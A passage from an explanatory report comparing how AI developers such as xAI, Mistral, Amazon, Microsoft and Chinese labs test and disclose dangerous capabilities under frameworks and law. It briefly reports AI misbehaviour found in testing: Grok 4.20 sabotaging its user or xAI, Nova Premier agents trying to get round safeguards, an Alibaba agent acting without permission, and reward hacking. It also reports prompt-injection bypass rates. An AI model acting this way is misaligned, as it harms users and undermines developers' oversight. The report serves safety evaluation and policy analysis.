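| Date of card | 20 August 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
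| VCT score | 60% to 71% | 61% | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Main hacking test | Cybench, 43% | Cybench, 39% | Cybench, 53% | CyberGym, 80.4% | CyberGym, 79.7% |
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 46% to 49% | 27% (modified) | 0.67% (regraded) | 1.90% (regraded) |
| Human baselines | Two biology tests | Biology and chemistry | Biology and chemistry | None | None |
| Outside safety testers | Unnamed, for cyber | None described | Unnamed, for refusals, deception and scheming | None described | Unnamed, for cyber; Scale AI, for radiological and nuclear refusals |
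| Stated view of the risk | Low with safeguards | No overall rating | Not much higher than for earlier models | Below an unstated biology threshold | Below unstated biology thresholds |

The apparent fall in xAI's virology scores from 61% to 54% is weak evidence that the newer model knew less virology, because xAI had probably changed the question set. It used only text questions for Grok 4 and 4.1, and when it compared Grok 4.20 with Grok 4, it reported a score of 55% for Grok 4 instead of 60%.

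The Grok 4.1 model card has the most useful human baselines. The model matched experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols (79%), but did far worse at reading scientific figures (34% against 77%) and somewhat worse at planning genetic cloning (46% against 60%). xAI cautioned that the baselines probably understate what a real specialist can do. In xAI's tests, its new filter for weapons-related questions missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when testers added prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack the system. xAI's framework did not specify whether the one-in-20 limit applied under attack. If it did, the filter alone would not have met it, though the model might have refused some of the requests the filter missed.

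xAI's most extensive testing for loss of control was on Grok 4.20. It adapted Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI model builds detailed scenarios that pressure another to misbehave. In scenarios about sabotage, Grok 4.20 worked against its user 14% of the time, compared with 23% for Grok 4, and against xAI 4% of the time, compared with 12%. xAI credited the model's greater honesty partly to its following instructions better, but this also made it more likely to cooperate with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4.

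Outside evaluators examined an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming, but xAI neither named them nor published their findings. The write-up is also careless in places. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans at planning genetic cloning, but its own results show the model scoring 67% and humans 60%. xAI wrote nearly the same sentence about Grok 4.1, for which it was true.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that it too arrived without a card. This time the gap lasted six days instead of six weeks. The card's stated purpose is mainly to show where the model is useful, and much of it covers coding and office work. xAI called the model's biology knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and inferred that it would give limited help to someone already trained. Yet Grok 4.5 scored higher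 on the VCT than the 60% that xAI had treated as a serious concern eleven months earlier. Without a human baseline or a stated threshold, readers cannot check the new verdict. xAI also ran its multiple-choice questions on weapons knowledge with the release safeguards switched on, which can hide what the model is able to do.

xAI corrected some of this in August. For Grok 4.6 it ran the biology tests without safeguards unless it stated otherwise, and it gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version, which they used to corroborate its cyber results. It also made a fairer comparison on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. In July, Grok 4.5 had led with 80.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 0% because it refused every task. In August, xAI used the results that rivals had published for their models without safeguards where it could. Opus 4.8 then had 78.1%, just behind Grok 4.6,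 and two OpenAI models came out ahead of Grok.

The Grok 4.6 card also includes tests of AI development ability that could have counted as safety tests, but xAI presents the results only as a selling point. The model scored 61.1% on an internal set of AI development tasks, higher than any rival xAI tried. In another trial, an earlier version spent five hours speeding up the software that runs Grok. It worked through 297 possible improvements, and xAI now uses three of the resulting changes in production. Meta sets thresholds for this kind of ability, but xAI gives none.

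### Grok 4.7 and the LatchBio benchmark

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, apparently without a model card. The model has a larger base than Grok 4.6 and a longer period of training by trial and error, so it gave the company more reason to test than the previous release had. xAI's announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), has two paragraphs on safety. They state that the model has new safeguards and that it topped a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, a biology software company, with 62.4%. xAI adds that Grok 4.7 leads other models both in helping with harmless biology and in refusing dangerous requests.

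*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the LatchBio benchmark as a test of how well models block malicious biology research. The benchmark therefore measures safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. The figure is also hard to interpret, because xAI explains neither how the scoring works nor how far behind its rivals were. xAI's own HackerBench also measures safeguards, and on it Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests that could serve either attack or defence. The announcement includes no VCT score and no test of hacking ability without safeguards, so outsiders learn less from it about dangerous capabilities than they did from the Grok 4 card a year earlier.

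### Criticism, law and insiders

Public criticism best explains why xAI published the Grok 4 card. If Hendrycks was right, the tests already existed, and critics only had to make it embarrassing to keep them private. European law could instead explain the timing. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and xAI noted in the card that its results covered versions available in the EU. Criticism seems to have had little lasting effect, since xAI launched Grok 4.5 and 4.7 without cards.

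Law is the best explanation for both revisions of the framework. The December revision came just before a Californian deadline and cites the statute, and the June rewrite follows the structure of the European Code. The EU may also have influenced when cards appear. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, gives 12 August as the day Grok 4.6 entered the EU market, the same date as its card. But the effect of legal pressure is much clearer in the documents than in the tests. The December revision added no new benchmark, and the first card after the June rewrite had no human baselines.

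Insiders' influence shows most clearly in the choice of tests. Hendrycks helped write the VCT, MASK and the weapons-knowledge questions, and xAI planned from its first draft to use all three. The limit on lying is also hard to explain without insiders' influence, since no law required it and no rival had a similar rule to copy. In June 2026, xAI removed that limit and the names of its outside partners. This is consistent with those insiders losing influence, but also with lawyers rewriting the document for European regulators and avoiding promises that the company had already broken once.

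Rising capability can explain the filters that xAI added after Grok 4's biology results. But it does not explain why, as the models improved from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.7, xAI published fewer human baselines, dropped its numerical limits and finally published no model card.

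## Mistral AI under European safety rules

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. It is now Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. Because the EU is its home market, it is less able than its rivals to avoid EU law by leaving. Mistral signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024 and the Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Yet both companies have published more about catastrophic risk than Mistral has.

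### From Mistral 7B to Large 3

Mistral released its first model, the open-weight Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Its paper on the model includes a short test of guardrails, in which a recommended system prompt led the model to decline all 175 unsafe requests. The test covered offensive output, and anyone running the model could delete the prompt. Mistral reported no tests of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, though such a small model could hardly have helped much with either.

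Mistral's models improved quickly, but its safety reporting did not keep pace. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*, the company had released Mixtral 8x7B by December 2023, and the model reportedly outperformed the largest Llama 2 model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* covers Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025 for which the company published more than a dozen scores in coding, mathematics and other skills. Stanford found no published risk evaluations, outside testers or risk thresholds. The scoring was lenient enough that a developer could earn the point for thresholds just by stating that it didn't use any, but Mistral had not done so. The company offered customers a filter for harmful text and had pledged to stress-test its models for child abuse material, but neither measure concerns dangerous capabilities.

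Mistral released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index found no paper or preprint describing it, though Mistral pointed customers to technical documentation on a governance website. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to 3 June, found no safety framework and no dangerous capability test, elicitation method or outside pre-release test for Large 3. It ranked Mistral last of nine companies. Mistral hadn't answered the institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that public evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

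### Large 4 and the October red-teaming

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mistral opened a preview of its next flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October. It said that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming the model before it released the weights, and that these testers would get a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". That version resembles a helpful-only model, and the announcement was a clear advance on what Mistral had disclosed about Large 3.

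But Mistral did not name the authorities or publish what the testers found about risk. The 29 October announcement of the weights instead included praise from customers, such as the consultancy Booz Allen, which reported that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting flaws in source code. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises.

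The red-teaming also had no visible link to the release decision. Before the testing was over, Mistral had promised to release the weights by the end of the month, and it didn't say what results would delay them. Meanwhile, it kept training the model. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding through a command line, rose from 28% in the preview to 41% in the released version. Mistral didn't say whether the red-teamers had examined the released version.

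On 6 October 2026, Mistral published its first known dangerous capability results, which cover only hacking. The preview solved 93% of Cybench, which xAI had used as a safety test, and scored 82% at reproducing and then patching real software flaws. Mistral presented the results as a selling point, without a capability threshold or an assessment of how much the model would help an attacker. Meta was more cautious about Muse Spark 1.1, which had a similar score on hacking puzzles.

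Mistral also reported that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. This rate does not measure the model's ability to carry out those requests. Mistral published no comparable results for biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. As of early December 2026, outsiders could find no public safety framework from the company.

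### Mistral's case for openness and regulating uses

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has long been sceptical of the fears behind dangerous capability testing. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, in *'A cover for the negligence'*). The risks he names in his foreword to *European AI*, a set of policy proposals from Mistral, are dependence on foreign technology, surveillance and economic decline.

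During the debate over the AI Act in 2023, Mensch compared general-purpose models to programming languages and argued that the law should regulate the products people build with them. This is Mistral's main argument about regulation, and it doesn't depend on dismissing catastrophic risk. The same model can translate a leaflet or write malware, and the company that puts it into a hospital or a bank knows far more about the likely harm than the model's developer. Rules on models also impose a fixed cost on every developer, which is harder for a small company to bear than for Google.

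This argument works well for ordinary products but poorly for catastrophic misuse. Someone planning an attack with downloaded weights won't register a product with a regulator. Even a law that covered only uses would work better if developers tested their models, because a hospital or bank can't judge the danger without knowing what a model can do. Mistral itself had outsiders red-team Large 4, which implies that it is worthwhile to test a model before anyone builds a product with it.

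The company's case for open weights is stronger, particularly in cybersecurity. Proving that a flaw is real is often the first step in fixing it, so defenders need much the same skill as attackers. Mistral points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the test of reproducing and patching flaws because they refuse the task. But criminals jailbreak closed models. A defender who relies on a closed model could therefore lose its help during an incident, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the defender's own computers.

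Defenders do benefit, but whether that outweighs the help to attackers depends on how good the model is at each task and how quickly organisations can apply patches. Dangerous capability tests would help answer the first question. The argument also applies poorly to biology. A software company can release a patch in days, but no one can protect a population against a new virus that fast, and few legitimate users need help turning a pathogen into a weapon.

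### Lobbying and signatures

Mistral pressed its view hard in 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, argued publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mensch denied trying to block the AI Act and said Mistral wanted it to return to its original focus on product safety. The three governments did not entirely get their way, since the final law kept binding duties for models, with the heaviest for those with "systemic risk". When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that a company described to them as Europe's independent champion was now working with a large American one.

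Mistral's later record is just as mixed. In July 2025, Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. About a week later, Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice.

Signing was much easier than building a testing programme, and it earned Mistral some goodwill with governments that are also potential customers. So the signatures are poor evidence that Mistral tests for catastrophic risk. They do provide a standard for judging Mistral's lack of publication, though the two documents differ on what companies should publish. The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework was February 2025, and METR's December 2025 survey included one from Cohere, a company of roughly Mistral's standing, but none from Mistral. The Code mainly requires companies to report to the AI Office, and it requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess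 or reduce systemic risk, so a company could comply without publishing anything.

### Three readings of the silence

Mistral may be breaking its commitments, meeting them in private, or building models that add too little risk to need the tests. It appears to be in breach of its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but it is much less clear whether it is also breaking EU law.

Mistral could plausibly be complying in private, because it does publish information when the law specifically requires it. The company used to say that it did not communicate about its training data. The AI Act requires a public summary of that data, and AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) records that Mistral now provides one even for a small model. Mistral last updated that summary on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's new powers began. A company that watches legal deadlines this closely may well have sent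 the Office everything it was required to send. But this is no evidence that any documents it sent contain thorough tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish far more than the Code requires.

The claim that Mistral's models add little risk can be about their legal status or their practical effects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the law's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and does not mention systemic risk. If training Large 3 took fewer operations than the threshold, Mistral probably did not owe the AI Office any safety tests for it.

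Large 4 could fall on either side of the 10^25-operation threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many it used. It trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in one to two months at 20% to 40% of their rated speed. Mistral could therefore easily have crossed the threshold, but it may not have.

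The practical version is fair for Mistral 7B but hard to defend for Large 4. Mistral ranks the preview among the world's top five models on an independent index of cyber skills. It could still argue, as Reflection AI did for Beam, that comparable open-weight models already exist. On the same index, the released Large 4 scored 51%, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 57% and 56%. For biology, no published score supports that argument. Beam outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Large 4 scored 41% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, against Beam's 3%. Coding and virology are different skills, and Mistral may have removed dangerous biology from its training data. Without a test, though, the reasonable guess is that Large 4 also outperforms the experts in virology.

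| Evidence | If Mistral is not complying | If it complies in private | If its models add little risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's files at the AI Office | No framework or tests, or only ones written after the Office asked | A framework and test results dated before release | A calculation showing too little training compute, or a reasoned comparison with existing models |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^25 operations | Below it for the legal argument; irrelevant to the practical one |
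| Outside tests of the downloaded weights | High scores that Mistral had not measured | Scores close to those Mistral reported privately | Scores below experts, or no better than older open models |
| Action by the AI Office | A demand for missing tests or a fine | Acceptance of Mistral's reports | Agreement that the safety duties do not apply, or that the extra risk is small |

Outsiders could get some of this evidence now because the weights of Large 4 are public. Researchers with suitable hardware can run the virology test on the model, retrain it to remove its refusals and test it again. A low score after a serious attempt at elicitation would help justify Mistral's silence on biology. If the score were high, Mistral could not justify that silence by saying the model is too weak, but outsiders would still need the AI Office's files to tell whether the company had complied privately or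 failed to comply.

### A hard case for law alone

Meta has published far more extensive dangerous capability tests than Mistral, even though Mistral signed the Code and Meta refused to. Mistral is also based in the EU and sells to European governments and regulated industries that care about compliance, so if law were enough to make weakly tied developers publish such tests, Mistral should be among the first to do so. The difference between the two companies must come from something other than law, such as Meta's new safety staff and greater resources.

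The evidence is weaker against the view that legal requirements lead more developers to do some kind of testing. Large 4 is the first Mistral flagship released since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and it came with the company's first announced red-teaming by state authorities. The timing fits legal pressure, but it fits rising capability equally well, because Large 4 was also the first model that Mistral promoted as one of the world's best at cybersecurity. The choice of tests points more towards capability and commercial motives, because Mistral concentrated on cybersecurity, the skill it was promoting, while the Code also covers chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

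## Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the smaller signatories

Mistral signed the Seoul Commitments but has no known public framework. Six other signatories with weak ties to the safety community had published frameworks by March 2025: Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, and the smaller developers Cohere, G42 (Abu Dhabi) and Naver (South Korea).

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA had lawyers, auditors and security teams managing product risks long before they built advanced AI. Their frameworks may therefore draw as much on ordinary corporate risk management as on the safety community or the AI companies that adopted frameworks first.

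In December 2025, METR compared the contents of twelve frameworks, including these six:

| Company | Risks covered | Capability thresholds | Commitment to full elicitation | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
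| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Deployment and development |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No | No | Development |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No | No | Deployment |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | No | No | None |

METR compared what the companies had promised, which leaves open how much testing followed at NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Cohere.

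### Microsoft's two-step procedure

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The company first screens models with a test that takes few resources, then runs more resource-intensive tests only on the models that the screen picks out.

The screen measures general abilities that tend to come before dangerous ones: reasoning, science and mathematics, handling long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to see improvement. It runs the screen at several points in training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. The screen applies to every model covered by the frontier AI laws of the EU, California or New York. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another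 company's model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft gives any model that shows "frontier capabilities" a deeper assessment. It works out how particular attackers might use the model and which technical steps would be bottlenecks for them, then tests the model on those scenarios. Elicitation can include fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, connecting it to tools, or having several agents work together. Microsoft also considers how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models.

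The model then gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each risk. For CBRN weapons, "high" means the model would meaningfully help someone with a general science education to develop a known weapon, or help an expert to develop a new one. Microsoft promises to release a model only if its rating is low or medium once safeguards are in place, and to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

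The screen is sensible for a company that builds many small, fast models, since testing most of them would waste experts' time. But it could miss a model that, like Llama 4, trails the leading models in general ability but has extensive virology knowledge. It could also miss a model that someone has trained in a narrow skill, because that training can take far less than a third of the original computing power. Microsoft doesn't publish the score that triggers the deeper assessment, so outsiders can't tell how likely such misses are. Microsoft plans to replace the general benchmarks with direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

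Microsoft's 2026 revision of its framework added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of risks. The change log attributes the update to the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither new risk has a threshold yet, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for them. The framework contains no results for any model, so its value depends on the evaluations and risk ratings that Microsoft promises to publish separately.

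### Amazon's tests of Nova

Amazon published its framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework sets one threshold for each of the three risks it covers, and all three are high. A model crosses the CBRN threshold only if it would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so a model could make an attack much more likely to succeed without crossing it. To cross the threshold for AI research, a model would have to replace human researchers completely.

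The first full evaluation under the framework covered Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes a biology test by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The firm put 120 questions to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each response. Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 questions directly. Those answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The experts had judged that the model should definitely refuse 44 of the questions it answered.

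Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the biological threshold. Amazon declared the model safe to release, more because its threshold is high than because the model is weak. The evaluation left out the Virology Capabilities Test. When Amazon later ran it for comparison, Nova Premier scored about 30%, above the expert average.

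A more basic problem with the hacking tests is that Amazon ran at least some of them with safeguards switched on, even though its framework calls for "maximal capability evaluations", which should show the most a model can do. In one puzzle, content filters stopped the model before it could finish its attack. In others, the model described the right approach but didn't carry it out, which Krishna and colleagues attribute more to safety training than to missing knowledge. If they are right, the low scores are weak evidence of what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards.

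METR noticed the same problem when it reviewed Amazon's tests of automated AI research, and advised Amazon to repeat some of them with the filters off. METR still agreed that Nova Premier was below the threshold. It had rescored the model's work on six research tasks, and every solution either failed to run or was clearly worse than the reference solution.

Amazon also put several copies of the model into 100 simulated research projects, where they had to cooperate or compete. AI judges looked for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get round safeguards and similar behaviour. They flagged 32.2% of the Nova Premier agents, compared with 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon's review found that none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold, but these results are mostly about loss of control, for which Amazon has no threshold.

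### A larger trial for Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next evaluation was much more ambitious. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants, far more than in Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. Nemesys judged Nova 2.0 Lite to be below the CBRN threshold overall, but found that the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring, although its framework did not require extra safeguards below the threshold.

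This is one of the more useful results from a developer with weak ties to the AI safety community. xAI had declined to test for radiological risks, and Amazon's finding suggests such tests are worth running. But Amazon didn't publish scores, group sizes or a description of what the control group could use. Readers therefore can't judge how large the radiological effect was, or how large an effect the study could have missed for biological weapons.

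Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the virology test, about the same as Nova Premier, and slightly lower on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so rising capability doesn't explain why the testing grew so much. It's more likely that Amazon's testing programme had become routine and was improving, since Amazon had promised in the Nova Premier evaluation to make its studies more rigorous with each round. Legal pressure may have helped, because SB 53 took effect in the month that Amazon published the results.

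The new model was better at hacking than Nova Premier, solving 10% of the Cybench puzzles without guidance and 15% with it, up from 2.5% and 7.5%. Grok 4 had solved 43% several months earlier. Amazon's testers also tried the model on simulated company networks, first letting it work alone, then giving it extra information where it had failed, and finally working alongside it. They saw only a marginal benefit, in cloud security.

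METR again agreed that the model was below the threshold for AI research. This time it relied mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, along with information that helped it rule out a severe elicitation failure. Its statement is therefore a useful check on Amazon's reasoning, but not a separate test of the model.

### Ergo and the limits of filters

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office tasks. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4% on a private set of software tasks, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

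Amazon responded to the radiological finding by filtering and monitoring what people asked Nova, which it can't do when people run Ergo on their own computers. Tests with safeguards running, like some of those on Nova Premier, would therefore miss the main risk. Amazon's framework commits it to publishing information about its safety evaluations for each frontier model launch, so Ergo's documentation should show whether Amazon also tried hostile fine-tuning.

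### Business harms at NVIDIA and Cohere

NVIDIA's framework covers both catastrophic risks and unlawful discrimination, a familiar concern in corporate compliance. According to METR, the risks that NVIDIA considers for a model depend on its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. This approach suits products with known customers better than open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, because people who download a model can ignore its intended use. NVIDIA may also have had less reason to develop strict tests, since Nemotron 3 Ultra solved only 4.1% of the private software tasks in Amazon's comparison, on which Ergo scored 65.4%.

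Cohere went further and left out almost all of the catastrophic-risk template. Its list of harms makes sense for a company that sells mainly to businesses. A bank that uses a language model is far more likely to suffer from insecure code or an illegal lending decision than from a customer building a bioweapon. Testing for those everyday harms also protects more people in a typical year. But the frequency of harms among paying customers is a poor guide to rare, deliberate misuse, and Cohere's framework has no capability threshold that would make the company reassess the risk as its models improve.

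Naver's framework, by contrast, is about loss of control and misuse, and it includes a timetable for evaluations and conditions for holding back a model. Amazon, Meta and G42 all left loss of control out of their first frameworks. Naver's example suggests that the safety community's ideas can reach a company with few visible ties to it. However, the framework sets no thresholds, so it is unclear what test result would make Naver hold a model back.

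### How SaferAI helped write G42's framework

G42 got direct help from the AI safety community. Campos (2025) says in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the AI risk management nonprofit Campos founded, co-wrote G42's safety framework. SaferAI advises governments and companies and also rates companies' safety frameworks, so any rating it gave G42 would partly be a judgement of its own work.

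G42's finished framework looks much more like those of the leading developers than like Cohere's or NVIDIA's. It contains all nine elements that METR looked for, while Cohere's contains four. G42's threshold for biological threats covers a model that helps someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or that makes it easier to design new and much more damaging ones. G42 also promised to work on safeguards for specialised models known as biological design tools.

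SaferAI's involvement is good evidence that a company with weak ties to the AI safety community can get a full policy from that community without hiring its own safety team. It is weaker evidence about why G42 wanted a policy. G42 had already promised a framework when it signed the Seoul Commitments, so that pledge probably explains why it wrote one, and SaferAI's involvement explains much of what it contains. A well-drafted policy also doesn't guarantee testing, which requires staff, computing time and specialists long after the document is finished.

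### Copied, adapted or both

Some of the copying is visible in the wording. Microsoft's critical level for CBRN weapons covers a model that helps an expert "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", a phrase OpenAI used in its first framework in December 2023. That framework also had the same four risk levels as Microsoft's. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its text and took its definition of an uplift study from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the leading developers share safety methods. Microsoft cites the Forum's work on thresholds.

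METR offers a fill-in framework for developers that are not yet at the frontier, with a blank for additional hazardous capabilities. Two companies that each started from such a template would produce similarly worded documents even if neither had read the other's.

The parts about who decides look much more like corporate risk management. Microsoft ties its framework to internal audit, board oversight, international security standards and NIST's risk management framework. At Amazon, a result above a threshold goes to the senior vice-president for the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then decide whether to launch. Large companies use similar approval chains for other risky products.

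Microsoft and Amazon mostly borrowed the list of dangers and fitted it into their existing procedures, while Cohere kept closer to the dangers its customers already worried about. SaferAI's work shows that the safety community's ideas can't be fully separated from traditional risk management. Campos argues that industries as different as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power arrived at the same basic steps for managing risk, and SaferAI has tried to combine those steps with the practices of the leading AI developers. A company that takes its policy from the safety community may therefore also be adopting some traditional risk management.

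## Testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and other Chinese developers

By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety frameworks, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul Commitments two years earlier under its old name, Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of whether their flagship models (DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5) could help with CBRN weapons, automate AI research or scheme against their developers. It also found no uplift trials, no account of elicitation and no public rewards for outsiders who discover flaws.

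Only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. It said it had commissioned no outside tests before release, so its own staff must have done any private testing of GLM-5. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not say whether they had commissioned any. All three got an F for risk assessment, slightly worse than xAI's D-. Z.ai and Alibaba still finished ahead of xAI overall, despite publishing nothing about catastrophic misuse, mostly because they earned a C- on current harms, where xAI failed.

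The institute did not cover Moonshot or ByteDance. Z.ai and Moonshot took their most notable steps, which concerned hacking, after the institute's June cut-off.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had no safety evaluation. The revised version, published in *Nature* that September, included one, probably partly because of peer review. DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house sets of unsafe requests, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher when combined with the filters on DeepSeek's service.

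These tests checked for offensive or illegal output, not dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek did warn that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, and that anyone could retrain the public weights to weaken the model's protections. Both warnings are good reasons to test R1's abilities without safeguards, but DeepSeek published no such test.

DeepSeek may have done further testing in private. The *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, 2025) says that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment and that the evaluation's timing and scope are unknown. It describes the evaluation as covering risks to public safety and social stability, which could include bioweapons but in China could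 also mean politically sensitive content. The newspaper's report is therefore weak evidence of dangerous capability testing, and it contains no results that outsiders could check.

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered the company's measures against it. Such measures could help keep AI agents under control, but they don't measure what an agent could do if it worked against its developers.

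Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team. It has disclosed more about how its models behave than about what they are capable of. The institute's reviewers credited it with being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour and with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The incident is evidence about loss of control, but it shows only what one agent did. A test would put the model in many situations and look for the limits of its ability, as Meta did when it told Muse Spark to underperform.

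### When a hacking score is an advertisement

Z.ai published one result for GLM-5 that looks like a dangerous capability test. The model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws that xAI later used for Grok 4.5, but Future of Life Institute judged that the score was not related to risk assessment. This judgment may seem unfair, since Anthropic used CyberGym in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7.

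The important difference is how each company used its CyberGym score. Anthropic combined the score with other evidence, including attempts to turn Firefox crashes into working attacks and a test by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, that simulated an attack on a company network. It compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, judged their hacking abilities roughly similar, and reported that it had tried to limit those abilities during training. Z.ai explained what CyberGym measures but did not say what GLM-5's score meant for potential attackers or for the model's release.

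Six months later, Z.ai also tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists the score of 84.5% among the model's results in coding and office work. Z.ai gave the model one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, with maximum reasoning effort and no time limit. To prevent cheating, it removed revision histories that could reveal the answers and restricted internet access.

This is better elicitation than in some safety reports. In Amazon's first hacking tests of Nova Premier, for example, content filters interrupted an attack. A company advertising a skill wants the highest score it can get, while one looking for danger may be relieved by a low score, so advertised scores can be good evidence of ability. But a risk assessment also needs a threat scenario, a comparison with the tools attackers already have, and a threshold that affects release. Z.ai provides none of these in the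 model card.

The CyberGym score is also a poor guide to how GLM-5.3 compares with its rivals. GLM-5.3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of one another on CyberGym, but the gap is much larger on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. With six hours for each task, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293, GLM-5.3 solved 130 and GLM-5.2 solved 39. A risk assessor would give more weight to the ExploitGym result, because an attacker needs to exploit a flaw as well as find it.

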